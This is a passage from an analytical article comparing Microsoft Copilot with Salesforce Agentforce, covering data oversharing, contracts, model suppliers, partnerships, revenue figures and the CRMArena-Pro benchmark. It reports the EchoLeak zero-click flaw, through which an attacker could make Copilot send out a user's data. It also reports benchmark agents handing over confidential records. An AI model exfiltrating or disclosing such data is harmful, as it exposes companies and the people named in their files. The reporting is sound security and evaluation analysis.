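3. The company buys Copilot, which searches everything that each employee is allowed to open.
4. An employee asks Copilot what is planned for her department next year. Copilot finds the draft because its meaning matches her question, even though she has never heard of the file.
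5. Copilot summarises the list in its answer. She learns who is going to lose their job, and may not realise that she was never supposed to know.

Copilot has not broken any rule here, and the employee could have found the same file in 2023 by searching long enough. Before Copilot, the company relied on nobody going through thousands of folders. Simon Azzopardi, chief executive of CoreView, described the underlying problem as "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up", in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*.

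Microsoft defends Copilot by saying that it respects those permissions. Administrators can also exclude sites from its search, which works well for sites they know are sensitive, such as payroll, but badly for sensitive files in unexpected places, such as a list of job cuts in the holiday folder. Excluding more sites makes accidental exposure less likely but gives Copilot less to draw on, so a nervous administrator can easily make an expensive assistant much less useful.

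Cleaning up the files avoids that trade-off. Cain and colleagues found that the value companies got from Copilot was closely related to how well they managed their information. Deleting an old draft protects the people named in it and stops Copilot from using it as a source.

CoreView surveyed 279 people who make decisions about Microsoft 365, and 66% of their organisations had delayed or cancelled a Copilot rollout over fears that AI would expose confidential files. Mitchell (2026), in *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks*, also reports that 73% were worried that AI was already surfacing sensitive information. Three quarters of the top executives surveyed had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of the managers.

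CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits when customers worry about their permissions. The survey also counts delays and cancellations together, so it doesn't separate companies that gave up on Copilot from those that sensibly waited a few months to check their folders. Most of the delays can't have been permanent, because the number of paid Copilot seats doubled in the first half of 2026. The 73% were reporting a worry, not actual cases of employees seeing confidential data such as a colleague's salary.

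ShareGate, another company that sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, also sponsored a survey. Its vice president Benjamin Niaulin told IT Brief New Zealand that AI and Copilot "didn't create the governance problem. They exposed it." He is right about the cause, although his explanation also suits Microsoft. Microsoft still deserves some of the blame if it sold Copilot as something a company could simply switch on. Gartner found that security work took more effort than expected, which suggests that many buyers saw it that way.

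### EchoLeak

Oversharing exposes data to colleagues, but a flaw called EchoLeak could have exposed it to outsiders. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an attacker could make Copilot send out information from a company's Microsoft 365 account without the victim clicking on anything. Anything Copilot could access for that user was at risk, which for an office worker could include a good deal of confidential correspondence. Information Security Buzz called it the first known "zero-click" flaw in a major AI assistant.

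SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported that Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, and its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. According to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (2025), Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in May. The flaw became public on 11 June. Customers didn't have to install anything, because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Still, about four months is a long time for a critical flaw in a product that reads people's email, and customers who didn't know about it couldn't take precautions.

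There is no sign that the flaw harmed anyone. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it in a real attack. GCVE's public vulnerability record, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dated 14 June 2025, that also lists exploitation as "none". A victim would have had little chance of noticing a theft that required no click, so this conclusion depends heavily on Microsoft's own logs, though Microsoft is also the company best placed to know.

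EchoLeak shows that Benioff's complaint could have come true in a more serious way than oversharing, but it doesn't vindicate his post of October 2024, which he wrote three months before Aim reported the flaw. One flaw can't show how often Copilot leaks data, and there are no known victims. The weakness isn't unique to Microsoft. Willison had already seen the same kind of attack in a dozen other products, and researchers later found a serious flaw in Agentforce.

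## Who makes the models, according to contracts and product documents

In an early 2025 interview with the investment site Motley Fool, quoted by Windows Central, Benioff explained what he meant by calling Microsoft an OpenAI reseller. He said Microsoft's people "repackage and resell ChatGPT as their AI solution" and didn't really make an AI of their own yet, although they were trying to. He also said customers had been left to fit the product into their own complicated systems, which had "not exactly worked".

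Frank Shaw, Microsoft's chief communications officer, replied that Benioff's attacks were "all about marketing, less about truth or substance". That comment is about Benioff's motives and doesn't establish who makes the models or what Microsoft adds to them. Contracts can show who makes the models, and product documents can show much of what Microsoft adds.

### What Microsoft had from OpenAI in January 2025

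Eleven days after the podcast came out, Microsoft (2025) summarised its contract with OpenAI in *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI*. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products like Copilot until 2030. OpenAI's API, which let other companies build software that sends requests to its models, ran only on Azure. Each company paid the other a share of certain revenues. Microsoft had put over $13 billion into OpenAI by September 2024, according to Fortune.

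Benioff was therefore right about where Copilot's models came from, but wrong if he meant that Microsoft made no AI at all. Microsoft released Phi 4, an inexpensive model that anyone can download, on 10 January 2025, the day of the podcast, according to overfeed.news. But Phi 4 was no substitute for OpenAI's best models, which Microsoft promoted as a reason to buy Copilot.

The word "reseller" fits Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service much better than it fits Copilot. The Azure service rents OpenAI's models to companies that want to build their own software, and Microsoft mainly contributes the computers, billing and security. With Copilot, Microsoft also adds functions that a language model doesn't have by itself. Copilot searches an employee's email and documents, limits the results to what she is allowed to open, and turns the model's output into changes in Word or Excel.

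In the surveys by Recon Analytics, people with access to both products chose ChatGPT over Copilot by about four to one, although both used OpenAI's models. If Copilot had been only ChatGPT under another name, employees should have liked the two about equally. So what Microsoft added, or how it built the models in, must have made Copilot less attractive for many purposes. Benioff's two complaints, that Copilot is only OpenAI's technology and that it is worse than ChatGPT, are hard to reconcile.

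### How the terms have changed

Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice since then, in October 2025 and April 2026. Several of the October terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's models | Until 2030 | Until 2032, including models made after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
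| Where OpenAI's API can run | Azure only | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud |
| Revenue sharing | In both directions | Continues until experts confirm AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

The October agreement also valued Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) lists as one of the changes that Microsoft can now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier contract had restricted this. If so, Microsoft lacked a leading model of its own in January 2025 partly because of that contract, and not only because of a lack of skill or interest.

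When OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026, Microsoft (2026) said that its licence to OpenAI's technology was still exclusive, but two months later the licence became non-exclusive. Under the terms in Microsoft's (2026) *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI's products still go to Azure first in most cases, but OpenAI can sell all of them through any cloud company. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% on the news, while those of Amazon and Alphabet rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

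Under the new terms, Microsoft no longer shares revenue with OpenAI. This makes it less like a reseller, which normally passes part of each sale back to its supplier. Rivals can also now offer the same models, so Microsoft has less to gain from simply repackaging them. It has to persuade customers to pay for what it adds to them, which Benioff said was missing.

### The models behind Copilot in late 2026

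Copilot no longer depends on a single model supplier. From 24 September 2025, customers who opted in could run Researcher, Copilot's feature for longer investigations, on Anthropic's Claude instead of an OpenAI model, according to a Microsoft notice reposted in Cloudscout's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Researcher and Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2025).

Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, pushed for this. *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) retells the story from the technology news site The Information. By mid-2025, Microsoft was hearing complaints about bugs in Copilot and its poor handling of Excel and PowerPoint tasks. Lamanna proposed to Nadella that Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models, an idea he recalled was "heresy" at the time.

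This is some of the best evidence for Benioff's view that Copilot disappointed people, because it comes from the executive who now runs the product. It also fits the trials, in which Copilot was weakest in Excel and PowerPoint, and Microsoft's statement that satisfaction scores doubled between autumn 2025 and summer 2026. However, Microsoft changed many other things about Copilot over those months.

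Claude then spread through the product:

- From 7 January 2026, Microsoft switched it on by default for most commercial customers, as McCann (2025) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*. Until then, customers had had to accept separate terms from Anthropic.
- By spring, people with a Copilot licence could pick Claude from a menu in the chat window, according to itelio's *Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.
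- Copilot Cowork, which carries out longer tasks, runs mainly on Claude, according to A Guide to Cloud's *Copilot Model Map*, an unofficial guide. The guide also describes the default mode of Researcher, in which an OpenAI model drafts a report and Claude checks its accuracy, completeness and citations.

The checking arrangement is awkward for the reseller charge. It combines the models of two competitors, and neither has much reason to sell it.

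Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted in June, however, that OpenAI's models were still Copilot's default and that Claude was missing from some features. Using Claude also has a drawback for security-conscious customers because their data leaves Azure, although Microsoft's data protection terms still apply. Microsoft keeps Anthropic's models off by default in the EU and the UK and doesn't offer them in its government clouds. Copilot may therefore be a rather different product for a British ministry than for an American bank.

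In July 2026, Microsoft began to move some features from OpenAI and Anthropic models to its own MAI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. Nadella said the first results in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot were promising, according to *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*, on the French site Developpez.com. Copilot Chat and PowerPoint were to follow.

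On 17 November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) introduced the next batch. According to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026), they include models for programming, cybersecurity, images and real-time use, and the programming model is meant for GitHub Copilot. The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026) describes Microsoft's pitch as centred on cost per task. That focus makes sense because Microsoft charges most office workers a flat $30 a month, so handling a request with a cheaper model improves its margin.

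Most users won't notice which company's model they are using, because Copilot's Auto mode picks one for each request, although people can also choose for themselves. Fenwick (2026) compares the model to an engine and Copilot to the steering wheel. Benioff's statement that Microsoft doesn't make the AI itself was accurate about Copilot when he made it and is now partly out of date. How far out of date depends on the share of requests that goes to each supplier, which can't be determined from a list of available models. If 95% of requests still went to OpenAI (an invented figure), his statement would still hold for most requests, even though it no longer holds for every available model.

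### What a model lacks without a company's data

Benioff also argues that a language model is worth little to a business unless it has the business's data, a description of what the data means, and rules about who may see and change it. In October 2024 he said Copilot had failed because Microsoft lacked all three.

Salesforce's *Claudeforce* (2026) describes a model with no access to a company's records as "a genius who's never seen your deals". If a sales manager asks such a model which deals are likely to fall through this quarter, it can only give general reasons why deals fall through.

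The company now gives the model its sales records, one of which reads "Stage 4, 200,000, 15 December". The model also needs descriptions, called metadata, of what these entries mean. Stage 4 means the customer has the contract but hasn't signed it, and 200,000 is the value over three years, not one. If the model treats 200,000 as the value for one year, its forecast will be off by a factor of three, with no indication that it may be wrong.

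There are also rules to enforce. The manager can see her own team's deals but not those of the team in Germany, and nobody can move a closing date into the next quarter without giving a reason. As with discount approvals, conventional software enforces such rules more reliably than a language model does.

Benioff made this last point in reply to Nadella's prediction that agents would replace business applications, which he dismissed as trolling. According to theCUBE's summary, he argued that putting a company's data into one enormous store and letting employees use it freely would be a governance nightmare, and that fixed layers of software would remain essential even with unpredictable agents on top. He also opposed companies training their own models. In a post that ITPro quotes, he said he had yet to find anyone for whom that had been transformational.

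Much of this argument is right, and Microsoft's customers learned part of it when Copilot turned up files that nobody had meant to share. But Benioff went too far when he used it to explain why Copilot disappointed people.

The quality of the model also matters. When customers complained about Excel and PowerPoint in 2025, Lamanna's remedy was to buy a better model, and customer records would have done little to improve a badly made slide. Benioff advertises his suppliers as though the model matters a great deal. In an October 2025 release (Business Wire, 2025), he described an agreement with OpenAI as bringing Salesforce together with "the world's leading frontier AI". Ten months later, he announced an expanded partnership with Anthropic and called Claude "the world's #1 AI".

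A company can also use data that it doesn't hold. In March 2025, two months after the podcast, Microsoft announced two AI tools for salespeople that worked with both Salesforce and its own Dynamics 365, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Takes on Salesforce With New AI Sales Agents*. Microsoft had also joined a Salesforce programme for sharing data between systems. Customer records belong to the businesses that use the software, and those businesses have good reasons to let more than one supplier's AI read them.

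### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft doesn't dispute that AI needs data, but says it already has the most useful kind because people do their work in email, documents and meetings. In *Bringing CRM into the flow of work and agents into business process*, Teper (October 2026) presented skills and agents that give sales and service staff customer information inside Teams. On this view, salespeople should be able to see the customer record where they are already talking, without opening the CRM program.

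The unsigned contract shows why this answer should be taken seriously. Last month a salesperson entered a closing date of 15 December in the CRM record. On Tuesday the customer's purchasing manager wrote that her budget was frozen. Her email is in Outlook, and the CRM record will be wrong until somebody updates it. An assistant that reads only the record, and not the mailbox, would miss the freeze and report that the deal is healthy.

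The mailbox is also incomplete. It may contain four versions of the price without showing which one the finance department approved, and it can't show how many similar deals closed last year. A good answer to the manager's question needs both sources, and in most large companies different suppliers run them. That gives Microsoft and Salesforce a reason to cooperate.

### Salesforce buys its models too

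By Benioff's standard, Salesforce would also be a reseller. It has long offered its own models alongside other companies'. In September 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) described a tool that let customers choose a Salesforce model or connect one from Anthropic, Google, Cohere or others. Since then, Salesforce has come to rely heavily on outside suppliers for its most prominent products.

On 26 August 2026, Salesforce and Anthropic announced an expanded partnership called Claudeforce. Its first product is a plugin that lets salespeople work with Salesforce from inside Claude. The plugin has 37 ready-made skills for tasks such as preparing for a meeting or reviewing a deal. It sends every action through Salesforce so that the company's business rules apply. Only pilot customers had it at launch, and an open beta was planned for September.

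As part of the partnership, Salesforce also uses Claude in its own products. Salesforce (2026) announced that Claude was the default model for Slack, including the Slackbot assistant, and for parts of Agentforce. Claude is also one of the models available to the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which selects an Agentforce agent's next step. Customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, within Salesforce's security boundary.

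Salesforce reportedly expected to spend about $300 million with Anthropic in 2026, or about 0.7% of the $40.9 billion in revenue it had forecast for the year to January 2026. In terms of cost, that small share fits Benioff's comparison of the language model to the sugar in a cake, but it doesn't show how much the quality of Salesforce's products depends on the model.

In one respect Salesforce is further from making its own AI than Microsoft was in January 2025. Microsoft had contractual rights to OpenAI's models and ran them on its own cloud, whereas Salesforce offers Claude through Amazon's. Benioff presents this as prudent. Around the February 2025 results, Windows Central reported him saying that Salesforce wasn't building enormous data centres and would use infrastructure that others had paid for. That is a reasonable strategy, but it makes it odd for him to criticise Microsoft for not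 making its own AI.

Salesforce and Microsoft both add something to the models they use, though Benioff could reply that Salesforce adds something essential to Claude and Microsoft adds nothing to OpenAI's models. Salesforce adds the customer's records, permissions and enforced rules, while Microsoft adds the customer's email and documents, permissions, and links to the Office programs. One set may be worth more than the other to a particular business. But if Salesforce's additions make it more than a reseller, then Microsoft is more than a reseller too.

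On 2 December 2026, Salesforce expanded its partnership with OpenAI, whose ChatGPT Benioff had accused Microsoft of repackaging. The partnership, now called ChatGPTforce, lets employees look up deals, update records by voice and prepare quotes inside ChatGPT. Its plugin connects through MCP, a standard way for AI products to use other companies' tools and data. OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, can monitor an important account and alert the salesperson in Slack if a support problem gets worse. According to Salesforce (2026), a company's existing permissions and approvals still apply.

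Benioff said in the announcement that the work "runs on Salesforce’s trusted agent infrastructure". This is the arrangement he had always argued for, in which another company supplies the model and Salesforce supplies the records and rules it runs on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, added that OpenAI looked forward to bringing its models to more Salesforce products, so Salesforce was already selling software built on OpenAI's models, as Microsoft was in January 2025.

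### What Copilotforce does

Between those two partnerships, on 17 November 2026, Microsoft and Salesforce announced Copilotforce at Ignite, Microsoft's annual conference. The partnership was surprising given the podcast. The fullest account is *微軟結盟Salesforce推Copilotforce 整合雙方AI與CRM資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report.

Its main part is a plugin called Salesforce in Copilot, with more than 38 ready-made skills for salespeople. Until now, salespeople had to switch between Office and Salesforce when writing to a customer or preparing for a video call. With the plugin, they can ask Copilot how their deals are progressing, have it write a follow-up summary after a call, and carry out some sales tasks without leaving Microsoft's programs. A separate product, Sales Cloud in Teams, brings customer information into Teams conversations.

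Salesforce and Microsoft are also linking their data systems. Salesforce keeps customer data in Data 360, and Microsoft's analytics service, Fabric, keeps its data in a store called OneLake. A company that wanted to analyse both together used to copy large amounts of data from one to the other, which takes time and creates two versions that can stop matching. The new link, Zero Copy, lets one system query data in the other without copying it. For example, a retailer could compare Salesforce's record of complaints with delivery times in OneLake, using current figures for both.

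The parts of Copilotforce are at different stages, according to overfeed.news:

| Part | What it is for | Status at the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce in Copilot | Sales questions and tasks inside Copilot | Public preview |
| Sales Cloud in Teams | Customer information inside Teams | Pilot, with an open beta due later in 2026 |
| OneLake to Data 360 | Using Microsoft-held data in Salesforce | Generally available |
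| Data 360 to OneLake | Using Salesforce-held data in Microsoft's systems | Public preview |

The part that brings Microsoft's data to Salesforce is finished, but the parts that would give Copilot and Fabric what Benioff said Microsoft lacked are still in preview.

Salesforce controls who may see customer data and applies the business rules, while Microsoft's existing compliance controls cover messages and documents. Before Copilot can change a Salesforce record, the user has to confirm the change manually, and the change must pass the same checks as any other entry. In the earlier example, Copilot could propose moving the closing date to January, but the salesperson would have to approve the change, and Salesforce would reject it if the required reason was missing.

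The confirmation step guards against bad changes but not oversharing, which could now extend to customer accounts. The security rules Benioff values help only if somebody has set them up properly.

Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, said of Copilotforce that AI is only as powerful as the data and context it depends on. Benioff has said the same many times. Miguel Milano, Salesforce's president, said the partnership put Salesforce into the interface with the widest reach in business software. Julie Sweet, chief executive of the pilot customer, Accenture, said it would help companies get value quickly from software they already had.

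The Copilotforce announcement quotes neither Benioff nor Nadella, and no comment on it by Benioff has come to light. He was quoted in the other two announcements, alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic in August and Altman in December. His silence this time is weak evidence of anything, including embarrassment at having called Copilot "the new Clippy" two months earlier, because Microsoft made the announcement at its own conference and Nadella also left the comments to a deputy.

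### Whether Copilotforce takes the criticism back

Copilotforce fits Benioff's complaint about grounding very well. Copilot largely lacked customer records, and the plugin now supplies them on terms that leave Salesforce in charge of the rules. He could fairly say that Microsoft has accepted his criticism and is using Salesforce's product to address it.

Salesforce is now building for Copilot, which doesn't fit Benioff's other claims about it. He predicted in 2024 that Copilot would not be around, and he also said that customers barely used it. Salesforce would have little reason to put its product in a tool that customers barely use, and Milano justified the deal by the size of Copilot's reach.

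Milano was praising Copilot's reach, however, and not its quality. Salesforce has made much the same offer to the users of three competing assistants within about three months:

| | Claudeforce | Copilotforce | ChatGPTforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 26 August 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Where the salesperson works | Claude | Copilot and Teams | ChatGPT |
| Ready-made skills | 37, for sales | Over 38, for sales | For sales, marketing and revenue operations |
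| Salesforce executive quoted | Benioff | Milano | Benioff |

Salesforce had already built 37 sales skills for Claude, so producing a similar set for Copilot probably took much less work. Supporting all three assistants is also a sensible precaution for a company that doesn't know which one its customers will prefer. Copilotforce therefore shows that Salesforce thinks Copilot has too many users to ignore, but it is little evidence of whether Salesforce thinks those users are happy.

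All three deals also let salespeople do much of their work without opening Salesforce, which is part of what Nadella predicted, but the rules stay in Salesforce, as Benioff wants. If people stop using Salesforce's screens, the company will find it harder to charge per user and will depend more on charging for what agents do with its records.

Copilotforce will also make it possible to test the data argument, which neither man could have done in January 2025. Benioff blamed Copilot's failings on a lack of customer data, and some salespeople are about to use the same Copilot with that data. If they find it much more useful than colleagues without the plugin do, he was right about the cause. If they still do their thinking in ChatGPT and open Copilot to summarise meetings, missing customer records were never the main problem.

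## The same tests applied to Salesforce's Agentforce

Salesforce published its first substantial figures for Agentforce on 26 February 2025, nearly seven weeks after the podcast. It had signed about 5,000 deals since October, some 3,000 of them paid. An agent on its own help site had handled 380,000 conversations, 2% of which needed a person. These figures were presumably the basis for Benioff's remark that few other vendors could show agents running at scale.

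### Sales and revenue

By December 2025, Salesforce had 9,500 paid deals, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025). Alpha Spread gives Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at the time, meaning what its current contracts would bring in over a year, as $540 million. The average deal was therefore fairly small:

$540 million ÷ 9,500 = about $57,000 a year

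That average equals the list price of about 160 Copilot seats, or of 78 Agentforce conversations a day. A few big customers probably pull the average up, so the typical deal was even smaller.

Sales then grew quickly, and recurring revenue passed $1.5 billion in the quarter to July 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*). On that quarter's results call, Salesforce said half of its bookings came from customers who wanted more credits (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). This is the best evidence in Agentforce's favour. Credits can go unused, but a customer who buys more has probably used much of the first batch and liked the result.

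| Quarter ending | Customers and use | Agentforce recurring revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 3,000 paid deals; 380,000 conversations on the help site | Not given | Salesforce |
| October 2025 | 9,500 paid deals | $540 million, up 330% on a year earlier | Constellation Research, Alpha Spread |
| April 2026 | Not given | About $1.2 billion, up 205% | Faisal |
| July 2026 | 2,000 paying customers moved into production, 70% more than in the previous quarter | Over $1.5 billion | Millward, Faisal |
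| October 2026 | 7.2 billion tasks | Not given | Faisal |

The growth rate for October 2025 is odd. An increase of 330% means that revenue was 4.3 times what it had been:

$540 million ÷ 4.3 = $126 million

That would be the figure for 31 October 2024, six days after Agentforce became generally available. Agents can hardly have brought in much of it by then, so Salesforce was probably including older AI products.

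Salesforce gave no revenue figure for Agentforce in its results of 2 December 2026, after publishing one in each of the previous four quarters. It instead reported the number of "Agentic Work Units", which had risen from 4 billion to 7.2 billion in a quarter. Faisal relays the news site Semafor's comment that companies usually drop a number when it no longer supports their story. Faisal also gives an innocent explanation, that Salesforce increasingly includes agents in licences customers already buy, which makes revenue from agents harder to separate.

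If revenue had grown as fast as the work units, it would have reached about $2.7 billion, and Salesforce would very likely have published that figure. Since it did not, revenue probably grew more slowly than use, though it may well have kept growing. Likewise, Microsoft gave no new total for Copilot seats in its latest results.

### Agentforce's share of Salesforce's revenue

Salesforce's total revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $11.35 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Salesforce Q2 2027* (2026), so Agentforce's share was roughly:

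$1.5 billion ÷ ($11.35 billion × 4) = 3.3%

The same calculation for October 2025 gives 1.3%. Salesforce prefers to report Agentforce together with Data 360, its product for combining a company's customer data. The two had nearly $3.9 billion in recurring revenue in July. That is 8.6% of the total, but most of it isn't from agents.

Agentforce hasn't made Salesforce as a whole grow any faster. Revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 13% higher than a year before, but $470 million of it came from Informatica, a data management company that Salesforce had bought in the meantime (Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026)). Without Informatica:

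($11.63 billion − $0.47 billion) ÷ $10.26 billion = 1.088

That is growth of just under 9%, compared with 9% a year earlier. Agentforce may have kept growth from slowing, since other parts of the business were weak. It may also have drawn some spending away from ordinary Salesforce licences.

Copilot is almost certainly the bigger product. Its 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year at list price, and even at half that price they would bring in more than three times as much as Agentforce did in July. But Copilot had an eleven-month head start and far more office workers to sell to.

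Salesforce's product names add to the confusion, as Microsoft's do. In 2026, Salesforce began reporting its revenue in two categories, one of which is "Agentforce Apps" (Salesforce, 2026). This category covers the applications that Salesforce has built agents into, so it doesn't measure sales of agents. According to *Salesforce drops ‘Agentforce’ from product names* (Dina, 2026), the company added "Agentforce" to about two dozen product names in October 2025, then removed it from some of the biggest products less than a year later. The main sales program, for example, went from Sales Cloud to Agentforce Sales and back.

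### How deals, conversations and transactions overstate use

Suppose an online store signs a contract for Agentforce. One of its shoppers asks the agent about a missing parcel three days in a row, but the answers are useless and the parcel stays missing. Each time, the agent takes perhaps a dozen steps to search the help pages, look up the order, call a language model several times and check its reply. Salesforce could still count this as one deal, three conversations and 36 transactions.

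A deal shows only that a company signed something. About 2,000 of the first 5,000 deals were unpaid, and a company can pay for months before its agent talks to a customer. On the podcast, Benioff said that Salesforce already had thousands of customers in production. That is hard to believe for Agentforce, which had been on general release for eleven weeks. In the spring of 2026, with a much better-known product, Salesforce moved only about 1,200 paying customers into production in three months (2,000 ÷ 1.7). He may have been counting unpaid pilots or customers of the older AI features.

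The number of conversations measures how much people used the agent, but not whether it helped them. Salesforce said the agent on its help site resolved 84% of 380,000 conversations and that 2% needed a person. The agent neither resolved nor passed on the other 14%, or about 53,000 conversations. Some of those people may have found the answer elsewhere, and others may have given up. The 2% figure is also weak evidence that the agent works well, because a company can get the same figure by hiding the button for reaching a person.

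Transactions are the least informative of the three. In October 2024, Benioff spoke of "a couple of trillion" a week. The 7.2 billion tasks for the 2026 quarter work out at about 550 million a week, so there were roughly 3,600 of his transactions in 2024 for every task in 2026. Use of Salesforce's AI has surely not fallen that much, so he must have been counting something very small, such as each automatic prediction about a sales lead.

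The newer count of tasks is better, but it doesn't only measure what agents do. According to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026), it also covers AI features, and Salesforce restated the earlier figure of 4 billion to make the two comparable. In December 2025, Salesforce (2025) had used another measure, 3.2 trillion tokens. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, so an agent that reads a 50-page manual to answer a one-line question adds many tokens to the total.

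### CRMArena-Pro

Salesforce's own AI researchers ran the most detailed controlled test of agents on this kind of work, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). They filled two Salesforce systems with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. The larger system had 54,569 records. Experienced users of such software tried both, and over 60% rated each one realistic or highly realistic.

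The researchers then set AI agents 19 kinds of task, with 100 questions of each kind for each company. The tasks fall into four groups:

- Workflow tasks apply a set procedure, such as sending a support case to the right queue.
- Policy tasks check something against the company's rules, for example whether a quote combines products that don't work together.
- Text tasks look for information in emails, call transcripts and help articles.
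- Database tasks pull figures from the records and calculate with them.

In the single-turn version, the agent received the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another language model simulated the user and gave the necessary details gradually, so the agent had to ask for what was missing. This is closer to customer support, where people rarely provide details such as their order number at the start.

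| Model | Single-turn success, business / consumer | Multi-turn success, business / consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.1% / 58.3% | 35.1% / 30.0% |
| o1 | 47.5% / 49.5% | 32.5% / 30.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9% / 46.7% | 30.1% / 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.1% / 36.5% | 26.9% / 23.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.6% / 37.5% | 23.7% / 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% / 26.5% | 21.0% / 20.0% |
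| GPT-4o | 26.7% / 29.2% | 19.7% / 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.2% / 24.9% | 16.3% / 15.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.3% / 18.6% | 19.3% / 15.8% |

The best model failed at over 40% of the tasks when it had all the information and at about two thirds when it had to ask for it. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed conversations and found that the model never collected everything it needed in nine of them, while the simulated user was at fault in only one.

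The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at 83% of single-turn workflow tasks for the business seller and 90% for the consumer seller, but at about 35% of text tasks. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. For some free-text questions, the researchers scored answers by how many words they shared with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words lost marks.

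The researchers also asked the agents for confidential information: other customers' phone numbers and orders, internal sales figures, and unpublished pricing rules. The agents should have refused, but no model did so more than 3% of the time. When the researchers added explicit instructions to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 24% of the time in single-turn tests and GPT-4o mini refused 63%. But with those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%.

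These scores are for bare language models, not Agentforce. The tested agents had two general search tools and a standard prompt. An Agentforce customer instead gives its agent a few narrow jobs, purpose-built actions and limited access to data. An agent with no action for looking up other people's orders can't reveal them, even if its judgement is poor. A well-built Agentforce agent should therefore have scored higher, especially on confidentiality.

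Even so, the results fit badly with what Benioff was saying at the time. The best model in the table that was available when he spoke to Bartlett, o1, failed about half of the single-turn tasks. Four months after he accused Microsoft of disappointing everybody, researchers at his company described a significant gap between what such agents could do and what businesses needed.

All nine models are now well out of date. Martin notes in *Salesforce and Anthropic Announce ‘Claudeforce’ in Q2 ‘27 Earnings* that Agentforce customers can use Claude for the agent's reasoning. Current models are far better at long tasks that involve software tools, but no CRMArena-Pro scores for them have been found. The old scores are mainly useful for judging claims from early 2025.

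### The trial that is missing

There is no known independent trial of Agentforce with real customers, randomised or otherwise. Microsoft is clearly ahead here, with its randomised trial at 66 companies and the government evaluations of Copilot.

A trial of Agentforce would be easier to run than any of those. A company could randomly send half of its incoming customers to the agent and half to its staff, then compare how many solved their problem, how many came back with the same problem within a week, and how many were still customers a year later. The software already records most of this. Salesforce has thousands of customers that could take part, and its own help site, so it is fair to criticize the lack of such a trial when the company says it delivers where others don't.

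### What partners and customers report

The least flattering evidence comes from the investment bank TD Cowen, which in the summer of 2026 surveyed consulting firms in the US, Europe and Asia that install Salesforce's products. A third of the firms saw strong interest in Agentforce, 56% expected interest but said projects needed time to mature, and 11% saw little immediate interest. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* quotes the bank calling adoption "subdued". None of the firms called Agentforce a driver of bookings, according to CBINEWS's *客户对Agentforce的兴趣增长，但转化为实质收入面临挑战* (2026).

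One likely reason recurring revenue still passed $1.5 billion is that so many bookings came from existing customers who wanted more credits. Companies don't need a consultant to buy more credits, so that growth brings partners very little work. Salesforce also includes Agentforce in its more expensive editions, which a customer may have bought for other reasons. Partners' sales were also weak in general. Only 33% met or beat their targets for Salesforce products, down from 43% a quarter earlier, and Agentforce can't be the only cause.

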